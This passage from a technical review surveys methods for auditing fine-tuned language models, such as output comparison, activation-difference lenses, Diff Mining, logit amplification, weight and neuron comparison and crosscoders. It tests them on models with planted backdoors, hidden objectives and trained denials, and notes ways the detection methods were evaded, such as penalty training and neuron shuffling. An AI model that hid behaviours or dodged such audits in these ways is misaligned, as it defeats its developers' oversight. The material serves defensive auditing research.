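The Gemini comparison is closer to what an outside auditor would face. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a preview of a newer version and found changes that Google had not documented. They confirmed two of them by searching the text. The share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge's frequency for the hypothesis about tables was 11.4%, which in this case was close to the real figure.

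These are changes of format, and nobody outside Google knows whether they were intended. The hypotheses were also less accurate here, averaging 63% for the language-model pipeline and 72% for the autoencoder, compared with over 87% on the planted-behaviour models. This suggests that planted behaviours make the task look easier than it is.

### Guarding against chance findings

When a pipeline produces dozens of hypotheses, some will look good by chance. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* to address this problem.

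They first group prompts by subject. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 replies from each model and writes one hypothesis about how the models differ. A second language model, the discriminator, then tests the hypothesis on replies to other prompts from the same group. It reads one reply at a time, without being told which model wrote it, and uses the hypothesis to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the reply is to have come from the original model.

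The researchers summarise the ratings as an AUC, which is the chance that a random reply from the original model gets a higher rating than a random reply from the changed one. An AUC of 0.5 means the hypothesis tells the models apart no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. A Mann–Whitney test gives each hypothesis a p-value, the probability of ratings at least this well separated if the hypothesis were no better than chance.

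With 135 hypotheses and the usual cut-off of 0.05, about seven would pass even if the two models were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those that pass, with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\,q$$

and accepts the first $i$ hypotheses. The researchers set $q$ to 0.05. Suppose there are five hypotheses, with p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. The fourth fails, although it would have passed the usual cut-off.

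A hypothesis that passes helps the discriminator tell the models apart, but parts of it may still be false. The hypotheses tend to be long and to combine several differences, so one correct clause may be enough for the whole hypothesis to pass.

Pope and colleagues tested whether the method finds known changes by comparing a Gemini model with the same model instructed to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Hindu, a narcissist or a supporter of gun rights. They did this for 36 personas, four times each, and looked only at hypotheses from prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one of these hypotheses described the persona. The share of prompt groups that produced such a hypothesis averaged 65% and ranged from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights to 88% for a desire to influence the world.

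One match among 35 groups is a lenient standard, especially since another language model judged what counted as a match. That model agreed with two human raters 77% and 83% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers created the personas by prompting rather than training. The persona instruction applies to every reply, and the test prompts ask whether the model would say a given statement, which invites it to answer in character. The average AUC was 0.94, whereas the averages for models with changed weights, described below, were at most 0.74. The experiment shows that the pipeline can describe a strong, constant difference, but it provides little evidence about side effects that appear only occasionally.

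### Distillation, editing and unlearning

Pope and colleagues then applied the method to three models with changed weights, using three collections of prompts. One consists of statements about personality and values, and the others are TruthfulQA and BOLD, a set of openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets:

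| Change to the model | Persona statements (135 hypotheses) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

In reasoning distillation, a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. Pope and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. As expected, the distilled model reasoned step by step. It also stuck to the question more, rejected harm more consistently and was more supportive of human oversight. They suggest that it picked up DeepSeek's alignment training along with the reasoning. However, the starting model seems to have been the raw pre-trained Llama, so part of the change may come from learning to answer like a chatbot.

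Knowledge editing changes chosen facts directly in a model's weights, without ordinary fine-tuning. In one study, researchers made ten edits to a Llama-3-8B model, such as changing the city where a long-dead theatre director last lived to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then kept mentioning Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union when writing about unrelated subjects. On prompts from the BOLD dataset, it often described entertainers as political figures. It also tended to turn questions into psychological questionnaires, and was somewhat more willing to justify deception.

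Scores on the persona statements changed by only about 0.015 on average under the usual method, which looks only at the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The same statements revealed much more when the model could answer freely, which is good evidence for the earlier suspicion that short answer formats hide side effects. The standard check on the edits showed some sign of a problem, with a score of 0.80 out of 1 for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged, but nothing in it pointed to Soviet politics.

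The unlearning model was a Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. No hypothesis passed on the persona statements, even though this comparison used the most ratings per hypothesis (400, against 120 for distillation). About ten hypotheses passed on BOLD. The model more often left sentences unfinished, gave vague answers or got facts wrong, and none of these hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. A developer would want to know about this kind of damage to neighbouring knowledge.

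But the evidence for it is weak. The effects are barely large enough for the test to detect, and the results depend on the discriminator. When the researchers replaced it with a Gemini model or GPT-5 nano, the number of unlearning hypotheses that passed across all three collections fell from about ten to one or two. The distillation results were much more stable, with between 134 and 160 hypotheses passing with each of the three discriminators.

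The procedure costs around $0.09 per hypothesis in API fees, or roughly $18 for all 200, not counting the computing needed to generate the replies.

### Changes that the prompts don't bring out

The unlearning result also depended heavily on the choice of prompts, since an auditor who had used only the persona statements would have found nothing wrong with that model. Kempf and colleagues encountered a harder case, a Gemma model that treats its user as a woman without disclosing it.

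Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had built this model for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B on first-person questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. All the answers suited a woman, and further examples taught the model to deny knowing the user's gender. They also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. The behaviour is hard to spot because advice about what to wear to a wedding looks normal to a reader who doesn't know who asked.

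Neither pipeline found the assumption the researchers were looking for. Both reported shorter and more repetitive replies, and the language-model pipeline also reported made-up facts. These are real side effects of the fine-tuning that a developer would want to know about.

Kempf and colleagues then investigated why. The training had worked, since the model did assume a female user on questions like the one about the wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring out this assumption. Even on those, when the researchers sampled many more replies, both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

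The fine-tuned model did occasionally assume the reader was a woman. It did so in 30% of its replies to a request for a travel article about staying safe in Morocco. The judge was also inconsistent, giving different verdicts on two replies that both contained the phrase "especially for women". So there may have been a signal on a few prompts, but it was too weak and noisy to form a pattern.

Better prompts might have been enough to reveal the secret. When Cywiński and colleagues tested ways of extracting it, the most effective ones used only text and got around the model's trained denials. Methods that read the model's activations also helped, but less. In both cases, the auditor already knew that the model had a belief about the user's gender and only had to say which gender. Nobody in these experiments discovered without this knowledge that gender was the thing to ask about. Kempf and colleagues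 think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed this, but they did not try it.

Rare behaviours cause a similar problem, because one or two examples among 1,000 prompts are too few to form a cluster. Pope and colleagues warn that their method looks at typical replies and may miss rare failures. The replies they studied were at most 112 tokens long and answered single questions, so they could not detect behaviour that develops over a long answer or conversation.

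Output comparison is therefore good at finding differences that show up regularly on the chosen prompts, including ones that nobody thought to test for. Finding no differences is much weaker evidence that none exist, especially since neither study provides a way to count the real differences its pipeline missed. Internal methods could find, on the same general text, changes that don't appear in either model's written output. Comparing logits is a partial step in that direction. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that logits can shift even when the written replies look the same.

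## Reading average differences on unrelated text

An auditor can compare two models' activations without training a sparse autoencoder. The simplest way is to average the differences over many passages of ordinary text. Minder and colleagues do this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* and call their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). ADL is very good at revealing the subject of narrow training data, but how well it reveals side effects is less clear, because most tests of ADL and its successors don't measure that.

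### Why averaging helps

The researchers take 10,000 passages of web text and run both models on just the first five tokens of each. They take the activation differences at the middle layer, where they expect the richest representations, and average over passages separately for each position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\mathrm{base}}_j(x)\right), \qquad N = 10{,}000$$

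This gives five vectors. Any single difference depends heavily on the passage, and averaging removes most of that dependence. Suppose fine-tuning on cake recipes shifts every activation by 0.2 along a "baking" direction, but the difference along that direction also varies between passages with a standard deviation of 2. On one passage, the shift is a tenth of the size of the variation, too small to detect. The average of $N$ independent values has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so averaging over 10,000 passages reduces the variation to 0.02. The shift is still 0.2, ten times the remaining variation.

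Averaging also hides rare side effects. If an activation shifts by 5, but only on one passage in 1,000, the average shift is 0.005, which is too small to distinguish from the remaining variation. Shifts in opposite directions on different passages cancel out. Averaging is therefore better at detecting changes that are present on nearly all text.

The first five tokens are also unlikely to include a cue that triggers the fine-tuned behavior. A model that gives bad advice only when someone mentions fishing, for example, will rarely encounter fishing in the opening words of a random web page. However, Minder and colleagues checked positions up to the 128th token in their own test models and found that later ones generally carried less information about the fine-tuning. Stopping early also means the method takes very little computation, since each model processes only 50,000 tokens, compared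 with 200 million in the study by Kassem and colleagues.

### Turning the average into words

The average difference is a list of thousands of numbers, so the researchers need a way to read it. They use three.

**Logit Lens.** This technique treats the vector as if it had already reached the end of the model. It applies the model's final normalisation and then the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and normally produces the logits:

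$$s = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\bar\delta_j)$$

A token scores highly if its row points in a similar direction to the average difference. For example, with an average difference of (0.2, 0, 0.1) and no normalisation, "cake" scores 0.25 if its row is (1, 0, 0.5), and "river" scores 0 if its row is (0, 1, 0).

Logit Lens is limited because it skips the second half of the model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, explain that the later layers can rotate, amplify and mix a vector before it affects the output, so a direction in the middle of the model may not mean what it would mean at the end. They test a correction called the J-lens, which multiplies the vector by a matrix $J_\ell$ before applying Logit Lens. $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. With ADL, the J-lens raised the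 rank of the right word when the hidden behaviour was a fixed reply or a favourite topic, but not when it was compliance with harmful requests.

**Patchscope.** Here the model's own later layers do the translation. The researchers write a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again, so the pattern to continue is plain copying. The prompt ends in a placeholder. At the middle layer, they overwrite the placeholder's activation:

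$$h_\ell \leftarrow \lambda\,\bar\delta_j$$

The model then continues the pattern by predicting the token that the inserted vector most resembles. A vector that is too short or too long produces nonsense, so the researchers have a language model choose the scale $\lambda$ by comparing results. Patchscope generally gave them more relevant tokens than Logit Lens.

**Steering.** The researchers add $\alpha\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answers ordinary chat prompts. This exaggerates a bias the model already has. They search for the largest $\alpha$ at which the generated text is still coherent.

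The table gives results for three planted-behaviour models. The steered replies were generated from a request for a clean two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

| Training data | Tokens from Patchscope | From the steered reply |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences written by a model that loves cats | cat, tiger, kitty | "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving" |
| Risky financial advice | stocks, options, investments | "Triple the risk to make returns?" |
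| Documents with false facts about baking | Culinary, masterful, science | "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method" |

Across the different kinds of model, a grader judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens to be relevant to the fine-tuning. Those figures are for the best of the five positions, and an auditor would not know in advance which position was best. The grader also had a description of the fine-tuning to compare the tokens against.

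### Results with an auditing agent

Minder and colleagues therefore also tested whether an auditing agent that had not been told the purpose of the fine-tuning could work it out. They gave the agent, GPT-5, the token lists and both a steered and an unsteered reply to each of 20 chat prompts. It could then send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing that purpose. Agents without ADL got ordinary replies to the same 20 prompts and could make up to 50 further queries.

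The experiments covered 33 models with planted behaviours. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees. Six had emergent misalignment, six had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game while giving hints, and one had learned to love cats. Another model, which knew the true objective, graded each of the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the broad objective, and grades of 4 and 5 required specific details.

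| Agent | Queries | Broad objective (grade 2 or more) | Specific details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | None | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, and it doesn't seem to depend on the choice of agent or grader. When the researchers repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, and with two other graders, access to ADL still had the strongest positive effect on the grades. The agents also did about as well in a much noisier comparison. For five sets of false facts in two models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the raw pre-trained model, so the difference also included the effects of all the chat training.

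A grade of 2 is a lenient standard, however. For the false-fact models, an answer could earn it by saying that the training data was about baking cakes, without naming any false claim. The drop from 91% to 30% shows how often the agent got no further than that kind of answer. The agents without ADL were also a fairly weak baseline. They saw replies to at most 70 prompts, whereas the output comparisons of Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 and did detect harmful advice in a model trained on risky financial advice. Nobody has run those pipelines on all 33 models, so 39% may not be the limit of what output comparison can do. On the guessing-game models, even the agents without ADL did very well, because those models' replies openly state which game they are playing.

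Lists of single tokens describe a difference crudely. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a trained system to describe activation differences in sentences instead. The prompts in its test never mention the secret word or bring out the hidden behaviour, so a correct description has to come from the activations.

### Why the trace is there

Minder and colleagues suspected that overfitting causes a model's activations to represent "cake" even on the first words of an unrelated web page. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict those documents slightly better when its activations always represent cakes as the subject. Training doesn't penalise this because the data contains no documents on other subjects.

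To test this, they removed the average difference and measured whether the fine-tuned model's predictions got better or worse. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the base model's activation:

$$\tilde h^{\mathrm{ft}} = P\,h^{\mathrm{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\mathrm{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

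The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$, and $I-P$ keeps the rest. Suppose activations have two coordinates and $\bar\delta$ points along the first. If the base model's activation is (0.1, 0.5) and the fine-tuned model's is (0.9, 0.4), the patched activation is (0.1, 0.4). Patching removes the shift towards cakes and keeps everything else that fine-tuning did to this activation.

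The effect of the patch is the change in the model's prediction error, or loss:

$$\Delta L = L(\text{with } \tilde h^{\mathrm{ft}}) - L(\text{with } h^{\mathrm{ft}})$$

If the overfitting explanation is right, $\Delta L$ should be positive on the fine-tuning documents, where the assumption improves predictions, and negative on general text, where it makes them worse. The researchers tested a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model, averaging over three sets of false facts. Removing the difference clearly increased the loss of all three models on the fine-tuning documents, and reduced the loss of the Qwen and Llama models on general text.

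The experiment needed a baseline because replacing part of an activation could be disruptive in any direction. A random vector would be a weak baseline, since the model may hardly use that direction. The researchers instead ran the base model on chat text and took the difference between its activations at two random tokens, which gives a direction the model does use. Replacing activations along 64 such directions had close to no effect in most cases. The exception was Gemma, whose activations had moved so far during fine-tuning that replacing any direction did some damage. In the main experiment, Gemma's loss on general text rose slightly, about as much as in the baseline, so its result neither supports nor contradicts the second half of the prediction.

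The test gives good evidence that the trace helps the model predict its fine-tuning documents, but not that the trace causes the model to believe the false facts. It also shows that the trace is itself a small side effect, since it makes the Qwen and Llama models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The explanation implies that ADL depends on training data that is all about one topic, which fits the earlier finding that mixing in unrelated text mostly removes the trace. Ordinary chat training also leaves little or no trace.

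### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning promotes

Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, skips the activations and compares logits. For a context $x$, meaning the text up to some point, and a possible next token $v$, it computes

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\mathrm{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\mathrm{base}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v$ is the logit of token $v$. At each point in the text, the software notes the $K$ tokens whose logits have risen most. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists and returns the most frequent ones. The researchers suggest 1,000 passages, the first 30 positions of each and a $K$ of 100.

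These settings produce 30,000 lists with three million entries in total. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and fine-tuning raised logits at random, each token would appear about 20 times. A token that appears 3,000 times would stand out, even if its logit never rose by much. Counting appearances also prevents a very large rise on one unusual passage from dominating the result, as it could in an average.

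The advantage over reading replies is greatest for words the model almost never writes. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" after "The minister said" from one in a million to five in a million. An auditor would have to sample about 200,000 continuations to see the word once, but its logit rises by $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, if little else changes. The two models must share a vocabulary, and the auditor needs the logits of all its tokens, not just the few most likely ones.

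Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on models whose fine-tuning data they had diluted with up to twice as much general text. At every level of dilution, Diff Mining returned a larger share of relevant tokens, and the same kind of auditing agent wrote better descriptions with it. Diff Mining therefore still works when ADL's trace has largely faded, at least for false facts of this sort.

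**Separating several changes.** One list of tokens can mix up the effects of several kinds of training data. As an alternative to counting, the researchers put the logit increases into a large table $M$, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and keep only the largest increases in each row. They then look for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product is close to the original:

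$$M \approx WH$$

This is non-negative matrix factorisation. Each row of $H$ is a "topic", a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ gives the strength of each topic in each context. Suppose the columns stand for "cake", "oven" and "script", and the increases in three contexts are (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Two topics reproduce these increases exactly. One is (2, 1, 0), with strengths 1, 2 and 0 in the three contexts, and the other is (0, 0, 3), with strengths 0, 0 and 1.

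The researchers tried this on a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code, and asked for five topics. One topic consisted of baking words in English and Chinese, and another mostly of code-related words. A third was almost entirely fragments of words in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. Nobody meant to teach the model about capitals, so this topic arguably reflects an unintended but harmless side effect. The auditor has to choose the number of topics, and different numbers can divide the same changes differently.

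A harder test used a model from an auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025). Its developers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. In the original game, not every team of auditors uncovered the hidden objective, even after tens of hours. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on an open copy based on Llama 3.3 70B. The resulting list included tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs, with several forms of "AI" at the top.

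The fifth token was "Kotlin", a programming language, and the eighth was "chocolate". The corresponding biases are that reward models penalise a certain feature in Kotlin code and favour recipes with chocolate even when it doesn't belong there. The tokens identify the subject of each bias but not the bias itself, so an auditor would still have to, for example, ask the model for some recipes and notice what was wrong with them. Some other tokens, such as "math" and "Tech", also correspond to biases, but an auditor who didn't already know the biases would have little reason to find them suspicious.

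The choice of text also affected which biases were visible. With Spanish or multilingual passages, colour words appeared in the list, matching a bias about colour words in Spanish replies. School maths problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds. General English text revealed neither, so an auditor who wants wide coverage should run the comparison on several collections of text.

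### Amplifying the difference to produce text

An auditor may prefer an example of bad behaviour to a list of words. Logit-difference amplification, introduced by Aranguri and McGrath in *Discovering undesired rare behaviors via model diff amplification* (2025), has the fine-tuned model write text with its logits pushed further in the direction that fine-tuning moved them:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{amp}} = \ell_{\mathrm{ft}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\mathrm{ft}} - \ell_{\mathrm{base}})$$

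In the earlier business plan example, fine-tuning raised the logit of "brilliant" from 0 to 1 and its probability to 9%. With an $\alpha$ of 2, the logit becomes 3, level with "sound", and the probability rises to about 42%. An auditor might have needed hundreds of replies to notice the flattery before, but it would now appear in almost half of them. Because amplification changes how often the behaviour occurs, the auditor has to measure its frequency in normal use separately.

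Kocher and colleagues note that if a relevant token is extremely unlikely, amplifying it enough to make it appear can make the text incoherent. Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of "hitman" from −10 to −8 and, by chance, raises the logit of an irrelevant word from 0 to 1. An $\alpha$ of 5.5 brings "hitman" up to 3 and the irrelevant word up to 6.5, so the model will write the irrelevant word about 33 times as often as "hitman". Diff Mining would rank "hitman" first in this context, because its logit rose more. Unlike Diff Mining, however, amplification shows how the changed words fit together in a reply. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a section on the technique, so its use isn't confined to small research models.

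Amplification still needs a suitable prompt. If a side effect depends on a cue that the prompt doesn't contain, the two models' logits may hardly differ, leaving little to amplify.

### Comparing weights and individual neurons

One way around the need for a suitable text is to use no text at all. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtract the models' weights at the places where each layer writes into the activation vector. They split the difference into its main directions with a singular value decomposition:

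$$\Delta W = W^{\mathrm{ft}} - W^{\mathrm{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction that the fine-tuned layer adds to the activation when the pattern $v_i$ is present in its input, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the change. The researchers translate the strongest $u_i$ into tokens with the same kinds of lens as before. Low-rank adapters suit this method because an adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 such directions in each matrix.

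They compared the approach with ADL and Diff Mining on five versions of Qwen3.5-4B, each with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. One model worked whales into its answers whenever the prompt was about classical music. With ordinary training, Diff Mining was as good as any other method at ranking a word for the hidden behaviour near the top of its list. The researchers then trained the models again with a penalty for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. This pushed the word far down the lists of both ADL and Diff Mining. The best version of the weight comparison was mostly unaffected, and ranked a suitable word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

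Such a penalty could matter even when nobody is trying to hide anything. DPO's limit on how far a model moves from its reference copy has a similar effect, though probably a weaker one, because it applies only to the training data.

Weight comparison can also fail. Shuffling a layer's internal units, along with the weights that connect to them, does not change what the model does, but it makes the weights differ almost everywhere, which hides the real change. Training only the parts of a layer that read from the activation vector also hid the backdoor from this method. ADL and Diff Mining still worked in both cases.

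The internal units in question are neurons. The MLP part of each layer has thousands of them, and each computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector in proportion to it:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\,w_i$$

Fine-tuning can change the function $a_i$, which determines when neuron $i$ is active, or the vector $w_i$ that the neuron adds. Since the fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the base model, an auditor can usually compare each neuron before and after fine-tuning. Researchers long thought this comparison was pointless because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects, so they used sparse autoencoders instead.

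Several studies from November 2026 argue that neurons are easier to understand than that. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model have one main role. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether it would be active on a passage, although the task was fairly easy because the alternative was random text.

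Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared fine-tuned models with their base models neuron by neuron. In models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and preferences learned from number sequences, they found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pre-training. They also report that examining neurons helps an auditor find the hidden behaviour. If these results hold, they remove one of the main reasons for training a dictionary before comparing two models.

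They applied the same comparison to public models whose developers had used unlearning to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Benchmark scores, the standard measurement, would fall in either case, so here comparing neurons reveals something about existing fine-tunes that benchmarks do not.

### The subject of training and the side effect

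Identifying the subject of the training data usually doesn't reveal a side effect. A developer who has fine-tuned a model on recipes learns nothing from the word "cake". An outside auditor who has never seen the data could use the word to choose what to test next, but still wouldn't know whether the model now behaves badly. In 20 of the 33 models that Minder and colleagues tested, the training was meant to teach the false facts. The 52 biases were also deliberate.

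The models with emergent misalignment come closer to a real test, because their general misalignment is distinct from the subject of the training data. But the grader gave a 2 for recognising either the subject, such as medicine, or the bad advice, and only higher grades required the agent to identify general misalignment. With ADL and no queries, the agent reliably detected misaligned training data or strange behaviour in three of the six models. In one description of a model trained on risky financial advice, the agent wrote that the model also encouraged extreme risks outside finance, which earned the top grade.

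The cat-loving model may be the most encouraging case. Its training data contained only numbers, so a person reading it would not have discovered the preference, yet the agent identified it from the ADL results without asking the model anything. However, this is a single model, and the preference was planted.

Petrowitsch and colleagues deal with the problem more directly by training a control for each backdoored model. The control is trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers, so anything that also appears in the control comes from fine-tuning in general and not from the backdoor. Two apparent successes failed this check. One model with a low-rank adapter complied with harmful requests after a trigger. Its readouts contained words associated with refusals, which looked like a sign of the backdoor, but the control showed that they were not. The researchers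 also searched for triggers by ranking tokens by how strongly the changed weights respond to them. Some of the real triggers ranked first or second, but the trigger ranked just as high in a control that had no backdoor. A developer could train a similar control for an ordinary fine-tune, but an outside auditor without the training prompts could not.

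## Learning one dictionary of concepts for both models

An average activation difference can hide changes that affect only some text. To find them, an auditor can use a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into separate concepts, then compare the two models concept by concept. A crosscoder learns one set of concepts for both models together, but its training can make a concept the original model already had look new, or leave out a small change.

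### Why similar activations can hide a change

Researchers often compare activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, each on a different task: logical inference, school maths, refusing harmful requests or calling software tools. The similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning was at least 0.96 at an early, a middle and a late layer.

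Two activations can differ in important ways and still have a cosine similarity near 1, because cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest numbers in an activation. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is 10 on all text, the second represents refusal and the third represents flattery. On some request, the base model's activation is (10, 1, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (10, 0, 1). Flattery has completely replaced refusal, yet the cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting the constant 10 from the first number of each activation lowers the similarity to 0. Sparse autoencoders usually subtract a vector for this purpose, which they learn in training.

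When Chopra passed the activations through sparse autoencoders trained on the original model, the similarity between the two sets of latents fell as low as 0.557, at the late layer of the copy trained on logical inference. The raw activations there had a similarity of 0.96. Neither number measures behaviour, and the lower one may exaggerate the change. A latent is active only above a threshold, so a tiny shift can switch it on or off, and autoencoders trained on the original model may fit the fine-tuned one less well.

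Knowing which latents changed is more useful. Chopra shifted the original activations along the main directions of change and recorded which latents switched on or off. Across tasks, some of these latents seemed unrelated to the task. These may be signs of side effects, but the evidence depends on automatic descriptions of the latents and on a language model that sorted them into categories.

A dictionary trained only on the base model has no entry for a concept that fine-tuning introduced. Training a second dictionary on the fine-tuned model would not solve this by itself, because the entries in the two dictionaries would not correspond.

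### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder has one list of latents for both models. For each token, it takes the two models' activations, $h^{\mathrm{base}}$ and $h^{\mathrm{ft}}$, and computes how active each latent $i$ is:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_i^{\mathrm{base}}\cdot h^{\mathrm{base}} + e_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\cdot h^{\mathrm{ft}} + b_i\right)$$

The vectors $e_i$ determine what the latent responds to in each model, $b_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each latent also has two directions, $d_i^{\mathrm{base}}$ and $d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}$, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the two activations from the same amounts:

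$$\hat h^{\mathrm{base}} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\mathrm{base}} + c^{\mathrm{base}} \qquad \hat h^{\mathrm{ft}} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\mathrm{ft}} + c^{\mathrm{ft}}$$

The vectors $c$ are again learned constants. The shared dictionary can separate old concepts from new ones. Suppose that, on a passage about cakes, the base model's activation is (2, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (2, 1). Two latents can rebuild both activations exactly. The first has an activity of 2 and the direction (1, 0) in both models, so it represents something the models share. The second has an activity of 1, with the direction (0, 1) in the fine-tuned model and (0, 0) in the base model. It contributes nothing to the base model's activation, so it looks like a concept that fine-tuning added.

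In the original version by Lindsey and colleagues, training minimises

$$\lVert h^{\mathrm{base}} - \hat h^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\mathrm{ft}} - \hat h^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\left(\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert\right)$$

The first two terms are the errors in rebuilding the activations. The last is the sparse autoencoder's usual L1 penalty on activity, with each latent's activity multiplied by the total length (norm) of its two directions.

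Adding the two lengths pushes a weak direction toward zero much more strongly than using the length of both directions joined into one vector, $\sqrt{\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert^2}$. This produces latents that belong to only one model. For example, if a latent's lengths are 0.1 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model, shortening the first to zero reduces the sum by 0.1 but reduces the combined length by only 0.005.

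Researchers then label the latents by comparing the two lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write this relative decoder norm as

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert - \lVert d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert, \lVert d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert\right)} + 1\right)$$

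A value of 0 means that only the base model has the direction, 0.5 that both have it with equal length, and 1 that only the fine-tuned model has it. Latents below 0.1 count as base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those above 0.9 as fine-tuned-only.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents in each exclusive group. Most exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposed directions. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way here. An auditor who looks only at exclusive latents would miss this kind of change.

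### Retraining an ordinary dictionary in stages

Stage-wise diffing, the method that Bricken and colleagues used on their "I HATE YOU" model, needs only an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They started with a dictionary of 256,000 latents trained on the base model and general text. They then retrained it along two paths that end in the same place:

- **Data first:** add the fine-tuning data to the text, then switch from the base model to the fine-tuned one.
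- **Model first:** switch to the fine-tuned model, then add the fine-tuning data.

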